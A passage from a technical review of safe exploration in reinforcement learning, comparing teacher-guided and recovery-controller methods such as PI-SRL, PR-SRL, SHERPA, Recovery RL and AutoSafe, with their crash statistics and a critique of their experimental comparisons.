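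| Business simulation | 12 / 10 | 100 | 513 | 9 | 90 |

The best noise width, σ, varies by a factor of a million across the tasks because it is measured in the units of the action. A σ that was safe for parking a car therefore can't be used to choose a safe one for a helicopter.

In the parking task, the car moves at constant speed and the agent only steers. The teacher takes the long way round an obstacle between the start and the garage, and its average return is 4.75. With the setting at 9 × 10⁻⁴, the agent had no collisions but hardly improved on the teacher's return. At 9 × 10⁻², its average return was about 6.1, but it hit something in roughly one attempt in six.

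The collisions make sense given how the familiar region moved. In one run at the higher setting, the agent had found a shorter path by attempt 50, on the same side of the obstacle but closer to it. By attempt 100 it had found an even shorter one on the other side, and by attempt 200 it had deleted the teacher's route from memory. The reward favoured moving closer to the obstacle, and the distance test allowed this because each new path became familiar in turn.

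In pole balancing, by contrast, the reward favours states far from failure. The agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 10,000 steps, and fails if the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 metres from the centre of the track. The reward is highest when the pole is upright and the cart is centred, so learning moved the familiar region away from both limits. At σ = 9 × 10⁻⁵, there were 126 failures in the first 4,000 attempts and 117 in the rest. These counts appear to combine two learning runs, so the failure rate probably fell from about 1.6% to 0.7%, half the figures given earlier.

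The helicopter results are the most encouraging. In ten runs of 5,000 flights each, the agent never crashed at σ = 9 × 10⁻⁴ or below. García and Fernández call its performance at these settings weak, but at 9 × 10⁻⁴ its penalty was about 36,000 per flight (a total reward of −18.01 × 10⁷), less than half the teacher's. At 9 × 10⁻³, the penalty fell to about 15,000 per flight (−7.57 × 10⁷), but there were a few crashes. More noise than that added crashes without improving the return.

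The task helped here because the teacher hovers fairly close to the target. The familiar region therefore started far from the crash limits, and the reward moved it even closer to the target.

In the business simulation, the agent runs a company against five hand-written competitors. In each of 52 rounds, it sets ten quantities, such as the selling price and the advertising budget. The company never went bankrupt at σ = 9 or below. At σ = 90, it earned the highest total profit of any method tested and went bankrupt only occasionally. At σ = 900, it went bankrupt more often and earned less.

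### How much of this is due to the distance test?

García and Fernández compared PI-SRL with two other methods. One was an evolutionary method that won the helicopter event in the 2009 RL Competition. It makes small changes to a population of neural networks and keeps the better ones. The other was Geibel and Wysotzki's weighted criterion, adapted to continuous actions. Both also started with the teacher's knowledge. The evolutionary population included copies of safe teachers, and the agent using the weighted criterion began with PI-SRL's memory of cases.

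The evolutionary method had more failures than PI-SRL in every task. On the helicopter task, its total reward was slightly better, at −7.13 × 10⁷, but it had significantly more crashes. All of its crashes came early in training, whereas PI-SRL's came later, so the gap in crashes would probably be larger in a shorter training run.

The risk-weighted agent learns risk from failures, so it needs many of them before it can recognize danger. In the helicopter task, it learned its risk function only around episode 3,000, after which crashes became much rarer. In pole balancing, this took about 6,000 episodes. In the business simulation, it never learned one because the company went bankrupt too seldom to provide enough examples. PI-SRL's distance test worked from the first episode in all three tasks.

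However, PI-SRL also had the teacher available throughout training, while the other two methods used it only at the start. Some of PI-SRL's advantage must come from being able to hand over control at all. A fairer test of distance as a warning would give every method the same teacher and change only the rule for calling it. García and Fernández did not run that comparison, so their results support the combination of memory, distance test and teacher more than the distance test alone.

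### When familiar states are dangerous

PI-SRL assumes that no known state is an error state and that the stored policy, followed without noise, never leads from a known state to a failure. These assumptions can't be confirmed from the memory, because it contains whatever the agent did in its better episodes.

García and Fernández tested what happens when familiar states are not reliably safe by starting the helicopter agent with memories from worse policies. With a policy that crashed occasionally, the agent still learned to hover almost as well as possible, but it crashed more often than when it started from a safe policy. With a policy that crashed on nearly every flight, it improved somewhat and then got stuck at a poor level, again with more crashes. In both cases, the familiar region was close to the crash limits from the start. Distance from familiar states is therefore a less reliable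 warning when the teacher, or whatever else filled the memory, behaved unsafely.

A familiar state can also become dangerous because the environment has changed. In the car-parking test, the agent had built its memory under milder conditions, and tripling the actuator noise caused collisions even with σ at zero. With still more noise, the car collided in every episode. Distance can show that the car is somewhere new, but not that the same steering command now has a different effect. The extra noise also led the car to new and slightly better paths, so failures and learning increased together here too.

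Mistaking a safe, unfamiliar state for a dangerous one usually does less harm than missing a real danger. The shorter route past the obstacle, for example, was unfamiliar at first but turned out to be usable. After a false alarm, a mediocre teacher takes control for a while, which slows learning but does no damage if the teacher can cope with the state. It may not be able to, because it has proven safe only on its usual paths.

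### What the distance leaves out

The method assumes that nearby states require similar actions and that similar actions in nearby states have similar effects. These assumptions are weakest where failures happen. A car one centimetre from a wall and a car touching it are in nearby states by any ordinary measure, although only the second has crashed. García and Fernández acknowledge that if the edge of the familiar region coincides with the edge of the error states, exploration will often cross both.

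Euclidean distance also combines unrelated quantities, such as metres and angles. The helicopter's state describes orientation with components of a quaternion, a standard way of encoding rotations. Between the target orientation and the 30-degree crash limit, these components change by only about 0.26 in total. With θ = 0.3, the helicopter could tilt from the target orientation all the way to a crash without leaving the familiar region, unless the agent rescales the numbers first. But a drift of 31 centimetres would make the state unknown, although the position limit is 20 metres away. A tipping helicopter also picks up speed and rotation, which increases the distance, but the warning then depends on that added motion. García and Fernández say a learned distance measure would be desirable, and they used only tasks where the Euclidean one had already worked.

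In their later survey, García and Fernández write that calling the teacher only once the distance exceeds θ may be too late, and they suggest a risk function that rises gradually instead. A step function is zero whether the agent is right next to a stored state or about to leave the familiar region.

### A direct test of staying close

*A novel approach with safety metrics for real-time exploration of uncertain environments* (Mannucci, van Kampen and colleagues, 2016) tested familiarity against direct information about danger. A simulated quadrotor flew in a room ten metres square, with a sensor that warned when a wall was within 2.5 metres. A run succeeded if the quadrotor flew for 300 steps (150 seconds) without hitting a wall or exceeding the speed limit.

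One controller chose the actions that kept the predicted state closest to states it had already visited. Another preferred states that it had visited or that the sensor had shown to be clear, and avoided those near a warning. Both were supposed to reject actions that they could predict would lead to danger. The first controller finished 44% of its runs, and the second finished all of them. Runs with random actions lasted 19 steps on average.

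The failures occurred in runs where the quadrotor started by flying straight. Each new position was close to the last one, so continuing straight looked familiar, and the quadrotor sometimes reached the wall too fast to stop. If it happened to start by turning, it kept turning in a circle, which was safe, but it learned nothing more about the room.

The ranking reversed when the same controllers had to hold an aircraft's altitude within 80 feet of its starting level for 60 seconds. The controller that stayed close to past states succeeded in 22% of runs, compared with 15.7% for the warning-based controller. Altitude responds slowly to the aircraft's elevator, and the predictions covered at most half a second, so the warning-based controller gave no warning of a gentle descent until it was too late to stop it. Preferring familiar altitudes slowed the descent, and the average run lasted 350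 steps, compared with 154 for the warning-based controller.

These controllers had no teacher, so their familiar states were the ones they had passed through. PI-SRL starts from states that a safe controller chose, which makes familiarity more informative. But the quadrotor's drift towards the wall shows how an agent can approach danger while always staying close to states it has already visited.

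### Keeping a way back

Requiring that the agent be able to return to a familiar state is safer than requiring that it stay near one. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues proposed a version of this in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), before PI-SRL. They call a state *supercritical* if no policy can guarantee that the agent will avoid damage from there. A state is *critical* if the agent can still escape but at least one action would lead to damage or to a supercritical state.

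One method uses a *safety function* that estimates the lowest reward the agent would receive if it took an action and then followed a backup policy. If that reward is below a threshold, the action counts as unsafe. The agent explores outward in levels, starting from a safe state. It tries all the actions there that pass the safety function, then does the same in the states it has found. When it reaches an unfamiliar state where it can't identify a safe action, the backup policy brings it back.

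Hans and colleagues tested this on a simplified gas turbine. More fuel gives more power, but it can also cause a humming that damages the turbine. At each step the agent may change the fuel level f by 0.05. The humming h then becomes the larger of 2fh and f/5, where f is the new fuel level. The turbine is damaged when the reward, 4f² − ((h − f/5)/5)², falls below −1.

At a fuel level of 0.9 and a humming of 1, the reward is 3.21, close to the highest possible, so the turbine seems to be running well. But even if the agent cuts fuel at every step from there, the humming grows to 1.7, 2.7, 4.1, 5.7, 7.4 and 8.9, and the reward on the sixth step is −1.65. Failure was already unavoidable when the reward was 3.21, so a warning triggered by a drop in reward would come too late.

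In two turbine experiments, the agent explored most of the area that can be explored safely without taking a damaging step. It used a hand-written backup policy in the first. In the second, it learned its backup policy from 324 recorded steps by a teacher and explored less because it was more cautious than necessary. Both experiments produced enough data to learn a policy that matched the best possible average reward, 1.166. But the turbine has only two state variables and no randomness, and Hans and colleagues left larger and noisier systems to future work.

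Mannucci and colleagues object that both this method and PI-SRL need a controller that is safe everywhere, which may not exist. *Safe Exploration Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (Mannucci, Van Kampen and colleagues, 2018) fully describes their alternative, SHERPA (Safety Handling Exploration with Risk Perception Algorithm). Before acting, the agent searches for a *backup*, a short series of commands that would bring it close to a state it has visited before. If it finds none, it doesn't take the action. The agent can therefore enter unfamiliar states as long as it can get back.

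SHERPA doesn't need a teacher, but it needs a rough model that gives upper and lower bounds on how the machine will respond, and a sensor that detects nearby danger. It avoided dangerous states in a simplified quadrotor task. It was not sufficient for systems with more complex dynamics, so Mannucci and colleagues developed a second algorithm, OptiSHERPA, which ranks actions with safety metrics. They tested it on aircraft altitude control.

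### Preferring what the agent can predict

An agent can also judge familiarity by how well it predicts the results of its actions. Gehring and Precup (2013), in *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Absolute Temporal Difference Errors*, call an action *controllable* if its temporal-difference errors are small on average, whether they are positive or negative:

C(s, a) = − average of |δ|

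The agent then picks the action with the highest value of Q(s, a) + ω · C(s, a), where Q is the expected return and ω ≥ 0 sets how strongly the agent avoids surprises. This measure covers both randomness in the environment and the agent's limited knowledge of an action, since either can cause large errors. The measure doesn't require a teacher or a memory of states.

On a grid of 18 by 18 squares, an ordinary step gives a reward of −1, and a step out of a slippery square gives a random reward between −12 and 10, which also averages −1. An agent that considers only the average reward has no reason to avoid the slippery squares. The agent that preferred controllable actions identified the slippery squares and kept to safer parts of the grid. It learned faster, and its returns varied less.

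Gehring and Precup then tested agents on the helicopter task, limiting each of the four controls to four values. Over 50 runs, agents that preferred controllable actions stayed in the air longer than an agent with ω = 0. The agent with ω = 50 improved fastest at first but became too cautious and ended with a worse policy than it could have learned. Gehring and Precup suggest lowering ω as training proceeds.

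Longer flights mean that crashes come later, but Gehring and Precup did not report the total number of crashes. A predictable action can also be dangerous. If an action always leads to the same crash, the agent eventually predicts it perfectly and the error disappears. After that, only the low expected return discourages the action. García and Fernández add in their survey that the agent has to learn controllability during training, so controllability offers little protection in the early steps.

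### Distance from danger and uncertainty about the model

Some newer work instead measures how close the agent is to states that were unsafe. *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) trains a network to turn each observation into a list of numbers so that unsafe states end up close together. The agent stores the unsafe states it visits and treats a new state as unsafe if its average distance to them is below a threshold. This replaces raw Euclidean distance with a learned one, but the agent again has to encounter unsafe states first. If training has not brought the unsafe states together, the average could also miss a new state that is very close to one stored state but far from the others.

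*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) measures distance to unsafe states in steps. For each state, a model predicts how likely the agent is to reach an unsafe state after one step, two steps and so on, up to a fixed horizon, and how likely it is to remain safe throughout. In a grid with water hazards, the model's most likely prediction was one step for a state close to the water and three steps for a state further away. Counting steps avoids having to combine metres and angles in one measure, and the agent learns from all its past experience rather than only from experience with its latest policy. However, the model needs examples of danger to learn from, as a safety critic does.

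Methods that measure the uncertainty of a learned model of the environment still use the original idea of staying near what is known. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) sample several possible models and require the agent to satisfy the safety constraints in all of them. They also limit how uncertain the models may be where the agent explores. The models should largely agree where data are plentiful but can differ where data are scarce, so a plan that is safe in one may be unsafe in another.

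SOOPER, the method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), also keeps a teacher, in this case a safe but mediocre policy. SOOPER adds the cost so far in an episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes its chosen action and then hands control to the teacher. The estimate includes a penalty wherever the model is uncertain. If the total reaches the cost budget, the teacher takes over.

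An unfamiliar state therefore triggers a switch only if the uncertainty could use up the remaining budget, and a familiar state triggers one if it is known to be costly. PI-SRL's step function cannot make either distinction. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER keeps the expected cost within budget throughout learning. The proof assumes that the safe policy meets the budget under every model in the agent's initial set of plausible models.

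## Does a gradual risk function prevent more failures than a sharp threshold?

With PI-SRL's step function, a helicopter that drifts away from familiar states gets no help from the teacher at a distance of 0.29 and full help at 0.30. By then it may already be moving too fast for any controller to save. García and Fernández (2019) write in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that calling the teacher at that point "only postpones the inevitable".

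PR-SRL (policy reuse for safe reinforcement learning) calls the teacher increasingly often as the agent approaches the threshold. With suitable settings, the helicopter never crashed during training at a noise level where PI-SRL, which uses a sharp threshold, still had a few crashes. But PR-SRL also calls the teacher earlier, which a sharp threshold set closer to the familiar states would also do, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the gradual rise.

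### A curve in place of a step

PR-SRL keeps PI-SRL's memory of cases and its threshold θ, but changes the risk function. Let d be the distance from the current state to the nearest stored state. The basic curve is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

risk = 1 − 1/(1 + eˣ), where x = (k/θ)(d − θ)

The designer chooses k, which sets how steep the curve is. At high values of k, it is nearly a step.

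On this curve, risk is only 0.5 at the threshold, so the agent would still fly on its own half the time there, and would often do so a little further out. García and Fernández therefore move the whole curve towards the familiar states by θ/k, which adds exactly 1 to x:

x = (k/θ)(d − θ) + 1

In the helicopter task, θ is 0.3. With k = 6, k/θ is 20 and the curve shifts by 0.05. At a distance of 0.25, this shift raises x from 20 × (−0.05) = −1 to 0, and the risk from 0.27 to 0.5.

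| Distance d | Step function | Sigmoid, not displaced | Sigmoid, displaced | Formula as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.35 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The last column is there because the paper's formula doesn't match its description. The text describes the curve moving left, towards familiar states, but the printed formula and the pseudocode both subtract θ/k from the distance instead of adding it, which moves the curve right. The experimental counts fit a leftward shift, since the agent with the displacement called the teacher in more known states and explored in fewer unknown ones. The minus sign is almost certainly a misprint, but an agent that used it would call the teacher later than one with no displacement.

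With the leftward shift, the risk at the threshold is 0.73 for every k. k matters more near the stored states. At k = 1, the risk is 0.5 at distance zero, so the teacher makes at least half the decisions however much the agent has learned. At k = 6, the risk at distance zero is under 0.01, so the teacher would control about 40 steps of a 6,000-step flight spent at that distance.

The gradual rise in risk also gives useful warning only if the helicopter drifts away from its stored states slowly. Because θ is only about the distance the helicopter moves in one time step, a helicopter heading straight away from those states can cross most of the curve in one step.

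### Choosing between the agent and the teacher

At each step in PR-SRL, the agent follows the teacher with a probability equal to the risk, and otherwise takes its own stored action plus noise.

This approach adapts π-reuse, which *Learning domain structure through probabilistic policy reuse in reinforcement learning* (Fernández and Veloso, 2012) describes as a way to speed up learning. An agent that has solved one task follows its old policy with probability ψ while it learns a similar task. With probability 1 − ψ, it follows the new policy, with some random actions mixed in. The probability ψ shrinks at every step of an episode. For example, if it starts at 1 and falls by 5% per step, it is about 0.08 after 50 steps, whether or not the agent is in danger by then.

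García and Fernández replace the old policy with the teacher and ψ with the risk function, so the amount of help depends on the agent's state rather than how long the episode has lasted. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) uses a different kind of gradual handover, in which a safe guide's influence on the learner fades during training.

PR-SRL also leaves out a safeguard in Fernández and Veloso's full method, which measures how much each old policy helps and can stop using one that doesn't. PR-SRL assumes without checking that the teacher's actions are safe, or at least safer than random exploration.

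The agent makes a new random choice at every step, so control can pass quickly back and forth between the agent and the teacher. Suppose the helicopter spends ten steps at a distance of 0.35, where the risk is 0.88. The chance that the teacher controls all ten is 0.88¹⁰, or about 28%. In the other 72%, the agent takes at least one noisy action during the teacher's correction. With a step function, the teacher would keep control until the helicopter was back in a known state.

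The random choice also affects which cases the agent stores. Whenever the teacher acts, PR-SRL treats the state as unknown, even if it is close to a stored one. If the flight's total reward is good enough, the agent saves the state and the teacher's action as a new case. The agent can therefore store a mediocre action from the teacher beside a better one it has already found.

### Starting with an empty memory

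PR-SRL skips PI-SRL's imitation phase. The agent's memory starts empty, so every state is unknown and the teacher flies the helicopter. As the agent stores cases from good flights, it takes over more of the flying.

García and Fernández tested this change separately by running PI-SRL, with its step function, from an empty memory. The agent scored worse at first because the teacher did most of the flying, but later caught up with ordinary PI-SRL. The two versions had similar numbers of failures.

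The empty memory therefore removes a phase of training without making training more dangerous, at least with a safe teacher. García and Fernández also write that the empty memory makes the start of learning safer. This is plausible because the teacher does most of the early flying, but the similar totals suggest that the empty memory prevents few crashes.

### Results on the helicopter

The main experiment had ten runs of 5,000 flights for each setting. The noise level σ was 9 × 10⁻³, the value at which PI-SRL had achieved its best return, with a few crashes.

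| k | Risk at a stored state | Distance at which risk is 0.5 | Crashes with the displaced curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | none |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.2 | none |
| 6 | 0.007 | 0.25 | none |
| 12 | 0.00002 | 0.275 | some |

At k = 6, the agent earned a total reward close to that of PI-SRL and the evolutionary method that won the 2009 competition, both of which crashed. At k = 1 and k = 3, the agent was as safe as at k = 6 but learned a worse policy.

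Completing 50,000 flights without a crash is strong evidence that crashes are rare in this simulator. If every flight had the same independent chance of crashing, that chance would have to be below about 1 in 17,000 for the probability of 50,000 clean flights to exceed 5%.

García and Fernández attribute the absence of crashes to the displacement, which makes the agent less likely to explore in unknown states. At k = 12, the agent had fewer crashes with the displacement and explored in an average of 46.55 unknown states per flight, compared with 122.31 without it.

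This explanation can't be complete, because PI-SRL never explores in unknown states and it still crashed. With a steeper curve, the agent also acts on its own less often outside the threshold. At a distance of 0.35, it does so about 24% of the time with k = 1 and 5% with k = 12, yet the crashes happened at k = 12.

A better explanation is that PR-SRL calls the teacher in states that PI-SRL treats as safe. At k = 12 with the displacement, PR-SRL's teacher acted in 739.36 known states per flight, while PI-SRL's teacher never acts in a known state. These early corrections probably stop many drifts before the helicopter reaches the threshold.

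The teacher also flew more with PR-SRL's gradual risk function than with PI-SRL's sharp threshold. PI-SRL's teacher controlled about 667 of the 6,000 steps in a flight, or 11%, while PR-SRL's controlled about 1,078, or 18%, at k = 12 without the displacement. A method that gives a safe controller more of the flying should crash less often, whatever the shape of its risk function.

### A business, a walking robot and worse teachers

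In the business simulation, PR-SRL with the displaced curve had no bankruptcies at k = 1, 3 or 6, and some at k = 12. Profit at k = 6 was again similar to PI-SRL's. This is weaker evidence than the helicopter result because the ten runs had only 100 episodes each, and a bankruptcy rate of 0.2% could easily produce no bankruptcies in 1,000 episodes. The agreement on k = 6 is still useful because the two tasks have very different scales, and PI-SRL's best noise level differed between them by a factor of 10,000. Dividing by θ puts k on a common scale, so a designer has some reason to try a similar value on a new task.

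García and Shafie (2020), in *Teaching a humanoid robot to walk faster through Safe Reinforcement Learning*, later used PR-SRL on a real NAO, a small humanoid robot. The robot started with a safe but slow walk and learned to walk faster. It learned more quickly and fell less often during training with PR-SRL than with the other algorithms they tested. This is an important result for the method as a whole because training failures matter most on physical robots, but it doesn't show how much the gradual curve contributed.

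All these tests used a safe teacher. García and Fernández also tried PR-SRL at k = 6 with two unsafe helicopter teachers, one that crashed occasionally and one that crashed constantly. As with PI-SRL, the agent learned to hover well from the teacher that crashed occasionally but not from the one that crashed constantly.

PR-SRL had crashes with both teachers, but far fewer than PI-SRL and fewer than the teachers. Most of its crashes came early in training, before the learned policy had moved away from the crash limits.

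PR-SRL's better results with bad teachers are surprising, since it relies on the teacher more. It may have done better because it starts with an empty memory. PI-SRL's imitation phase stores whatever the teacher does in unfamiliar states, whether or not the flight goes well. PR-SRL stores cases only from flights that score close to the best so far, which excludes most of the teacher's crashes. García and Fernández tested the empty memory separately only with the safe teacher, so the advantage with bad teachers may have little to do with the gradual curve.

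### The missing comparison

In the helicopter task, García and Fernández tested the step function only at θ = 0.3. At k = 6, the displaced curve reaches a risk of 0.5 at a distance of 0.25. A step at 0.25 or 0.20 would also call the teacher in states where PI-SRL's agent flies alone. Without a comparison to such a step, the study can't show that a gradual curve is safer than a strict step.

The curve without the displacement comes closest to testing smoothness alone, because it is centred on 0.3, the same distance as the step. At k = 6, it produced fewer crashes than PI-SRL and a similar return. Smoothing therefore seems to have helped, but the crashes disappeared only when the curve was also moved inwards by 0.05, which made the teacher start to act earlier. Even the curve centred on 0.3 gives the teacher more control than the step does, which could explain part of the benefit of smoothing.

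There are reasons to expect either design to do better. A sharp threshold bans all exploration beyond it, including exploration that would have led to a better path, while a gradual function allows some. But a sharp threshold never interrupts the teacher during a correction.

A fair test would adjust the step function until the teacher controlled as many time steps per flight as it does under the gradual curve, then compare crashes and returns. The adjustment would have to change only the distance at which the teacher takes over. In PI-SRL, θ also determines which states the agent stores and how large its memory is, so lowering θ would change those as well.

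### What it costs to find k and σ

The designer has to find k and σ by trial and error. García and Fernández recommend starting with σ = 9 × 10⁻⁷, as in PI-SRL, and k = 1, which gives the flattest curve. The designer then raises k step by step, up to about 12, until the agent learns a good enough policy. If no value of k works, the designer multiplies σ by ten and starts again from k = 1.

This order is sensible because each setting is only slightly riskier than the one before, but it can take a long time. With four values of k for each σ, the designer would go through 18 other settings before reaching σ = 9 × 10⁻³ and k = 6. A full run of 5,000 flights for each would total 90,000 flights. Most would probably not crash, since PI-SRL never crashed at lower noise levels even with a step function.

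A designer who tries k = 12 to see whether the return improves will cause some crashes. García and Fernández point out that the designer could stop at k = 6, given how well the agent performs there. But they knew what a good return looked like because they had tested PI-SRL at higher and lower noise levels in 2012, and those tests caused crashes. They also took σ directly from that study. The count of zero crashes at k = 6 doesn't include those earlier crashes, and someone with a new machine would have to decide when to stop without any previous results.

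### A later test with stricter switches

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) came much closer to the missing comparison in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*. They tested a sharp switch and a gradual one at five thresholds each, with the same backup controller and measure of danger.

They measure danger by a safety margin calculated from an approximate model of the machine, rather than by distance from familiar states. The margin is 1 at the backup controller's resting point and 0 at the edge of the region where, according to the model, the controller can keep the machine safe. The sharp method, SimplexRL, gives the backup controller full control when the margin drops to the threshold. A higher threshold is therefore stricter, and at a threshold of 1 the backup controller is always in charge.

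The gradual method, AutoSafe, blends the two controllers' actions instead of choosing one at random:

action = (1 − λ) · agent's action + λ · backup controller's action

The weight λ depends on m, the margin rescaled so that it is 1 in clearly safe states and 0 at the threshold:

λ = (e^(p(1 − m)) − 1)/(e^p − 1)

Here p has the same role as k in PR-SRL. Halfway to the threshold, at m = 0.5, λ is 0.38 if p = 1 and 0.007 if p = 10. At the threshold, λ is always 1, so AutoSafe keeps the sharp switch but adds a gradual rise in λ before it. The agent learns p along with its policy, so p needs no manual tuning.

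Blending also scales the agent's exploration noise by 1 − λ, so the noise decreases as danger increases. García and Fernández had suggested something similar as future work, with more noise far from unknown states and less near them.

Neither method had any safety violations when balancing a pole on a cart or controlling blood sugar, two of the four simulated tasks. The other two were flying a quadrotor to a target and walking a four-legged robot over uneven ground. The table gives averages over five runs, with the gradual method first in each pair.

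| Threshold | Quadrotor violations | Quadrotor return | Walking violations | Walking return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 / 53.6 | 498 / 143 | 1.0 / 1.4 | 3,485 / 1,559 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 / 30.4 | 564 / 14 | 0.6 / 0.6 | 2,550 / 2,073 |
| 0.5 | 0 / 50.0 | 741 / 18 | 0 / 0.2 | 2,015 / 1,881 |
| 0.75 | 0 / 0 | 694 / 23 | 0 / 0 | 1,479 / 1,970 |
| 1 | 0 / 0 | 10 / 11 | 0 / 0 | 1,417 / 1,417 |

The sharp switch had no violations in either task once its threshold was 0.75, so a gradual approach is not necessary to avoid failures, at least with a backup controller this reliable. At equal thresholds, the gradual method is more cautious because it starts to intervene before the threshold, so it is fairer to compare the best return that each method achieved without violations.

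On the quadrotor, the gradual method's best return without violations was 741, against 23 for the sharp switch, which kept the quadrotor safe only at a setting where it learned almost nothing. For the walking robot, the best returns without violations were 2,015 and 1,970, a gap far smaller than the differences between runs. The gradual method did somewhat better at balancing the pole, and the sharp switch did slightly better at controlling blood sugar.

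The paper's main results table reports better results for AutoSafe, with zero violations in all four tasks. Its AutoSafe figures for the quadrotor and the walking robot match those for a threshold of 0.5, although the paper states that the default is 0. At 0, AutoSafe averaged one violation in each of those two tasks.

Cao and colleagues argue that agents learn poorly under sharp switches because, once the backup controller has taken over, the result is the same whatever action the agent chooses. The agent therefore gets little information about how to avoid the next takeover. They showed this with a cart whose backup controller steered it to one position while the task rewarded another, 10 or 20 centimetres away. Under the sharp switch, takeovers became less frequent for about 20,000 steps and then levelled off. With blending, the agent relied on the backup controller less and less.

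This problem affects agents that learn by adjusting a neural network to follow a critic's estimates. PR-SRL's agent instead replaces stored actions one at a time, so the quadrotor result is not evidence that PR-SRL's curve improved the agent's learning.

A gradual handover from a safe controller to a learner can also fail badly if it doesn't depend on how close danger is. *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (2024) introduced a method that blends the two, and it was the only method tested there with no failures in the first 100 training episodes. Cao and colleagues retested this kind of blending under the name AdaLam. It had no violations in the blood sugar task, but averaged about 960 with the walking robot and 47,000 with the quadrotor. AdaLam sets its weights to improve task performance and has no rule that returns control to the safe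 controller when danger is close. Violations rose sharply as the safe controller's share shrank.

A sharp switch to a backup controller doesn't have to hold back learning. Daneshmand and colleagues keep the switch but correct the learning rule so that it doesn't treat the backup controller's actions as the agent's. On three simulated robots, their agent fell far less often in training than a standard learner without a backup, and its final reward was at least as high.

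## How much does a recovery controller reduce failures?

A recovery policy takes over when risk is high and steers the machine back to safer states. This is easier than performing the whole task, as the teacher in PR-SRL must. For example, a recovery policy for a walking robot may only need to keep the robot upright. In simulation, adding a recovery policy has cut falls during training by a factor of 255 on one robot and tripled them on another. Most of the difference comes from when the recovery policy takes over and how often it succeeds.

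Some methods decide when to switch to the recovery controller by scoring the learner's proposed action, and others by scoring the current state. In both cases, the learner trains on data in which the recovery controller chose some of the actions, and methods differ in how they handle this.

### Recovery RL

In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) trained both controllers by reinforcement learning. The task policy maximises only reward, while the recovery policy looks only for the action with the lowest estimated risk. The researchers separated the two because a single policy pursuing both aims has to compromise between them.

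The risk estimate comes from a safety critic like the one in SQRL. Before the task begins, the critic and the recovery policy train on recorded steps that include failures but don't need to include any successes. To produce the failures in navigation tasks, the researchers started the agent in different places and drove it into the nearest obstacle. For a simulated robot arm, they steered the gripper towards a group of blocks and added noise when it got close, so that it sometimes knocked one over. The maze recordings contained 1,163 failures in 10,000 steps, and the recordings for lifting a block contained 363 in 20,000.

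During the task, the task policy proposes an action a in state s. If the critic's estimate Q(s, a) is at most the threshold ε, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, the recovery policy chooses the action. Because the critic scores the proposed action and not just the state, it can block a dangerous action before the agent takes it.

The critic discounts future failures heavily, so takeovers come late. In one navigation task, the discount factor was 0.8 and the takeover threshold ε was 0.3. An action that makes a failure certain in five steps scores 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33 and triggers a takeover, but one that makes it certain in six steps scores 0.26 and does not. By the same calculation, the settings for the other tasks give between two and eight steps of warning, and the recovery policy has to prevent the failure in that time.

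After a takeover, the agent stores the action that the task policy *proposed*, together with what happened when the recovery policy acted. This treats the recovery policy as part of the environment, so the task policy learns that proposing to drive into a wall leads to being steered away from it. If the agent stored the recovery action instead, the task policy would not learn what its own proposal leads to and might keep making it. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely managed to lift the block. The critic and the recovery policy train on the actions the agent actually took.

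### What Recovery RL achieved

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared the method with five other safe learning methods on six simulated tasks, with ten runs each. They also ran each method three times on a da Vinci surgical robot, which had to use camera images to move its tip to within 2 mm of a target without touching plastic obstacles.

The main measure in the Recovery RL paper is the number of successes divided by the number of failures, with 1 added to each to avoid dividing by zero. In simulation, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times better than the next best method, and on the physical robot it scored 3 times better.

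A better ratio does not necessarily mean fewer failures. An agent with 100 successes and 9 failures scores 101/10 = 10.1. An agent with 400 successes and 39 failures scores almost the same, despite having about four times as many failures. The separate counts for Recovery RL are reassuring because it was among the safest methods in every simulated task, and any method that failed less often also succeeded less often.

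The comparison is unusually fair because every method that used a safety critic had the same one, pretrained on the same recordings. SQRL, for example, used the critic to filter its policy's actions, while Recovery RL used it to train a second policy to find safer actions.

The quality of the recovery policy also mattered. One version was a neural network trained to lower the critic's risk estimate. The other learned a model of how the environment responds and used it to plan 5 to 15 steps ahead. Both beat the earlier methods in all four navigation tasks, but only the planner beat them in the two tasks with blocks. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that planning makes up for errors in the critic.

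Performance in the block-lifting task fell sharply without training on recorded failures. It fell much less when the critic and recovery policy trained on the recordings but stopped learning afterwards. The agent still did well with only 1,000 recorded steps, which would include about 18 failures if failures were as common as in the full set.

The remaining failures had different causes in different tasks. In the block-lifting task, at least 95% happened when the recovery policy was already in control, as did more than 80% in the maze. The critic had flagged the danger in these cases, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy took poor actions, and these counts don't show which. On the surgical robot, no failures happened under the recovery policy. The critic had failed to detect the danger every time, so a better recovery policy would not have helped.

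### A safety policy trained before the task

In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) trained an agent to reach any position it is given. Before exploration began, they trained a safety policy in a simulator that could start it from any state, then froze it. The safety policy doesn't receive the goal, because keeping a drone level takes the same skill wherever the drone is going.

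The safety policy gets a reward of 1 for every step in a calm region and 0 elsewhere. In the pole-balancing task, for example, the pole has to be nearly upright, with both pole and cart moving slowly. If it reaches that region after T steps and stays there, its discounted return is γᵀ/(1 − γ). Solving for T turns a predicted return into a recovery time:

T = log((1 − γ) · return) / log γ

With γ = 0.99, a predicted return of 50 means that the safety policy needs about 69 steps to reach the calm region.

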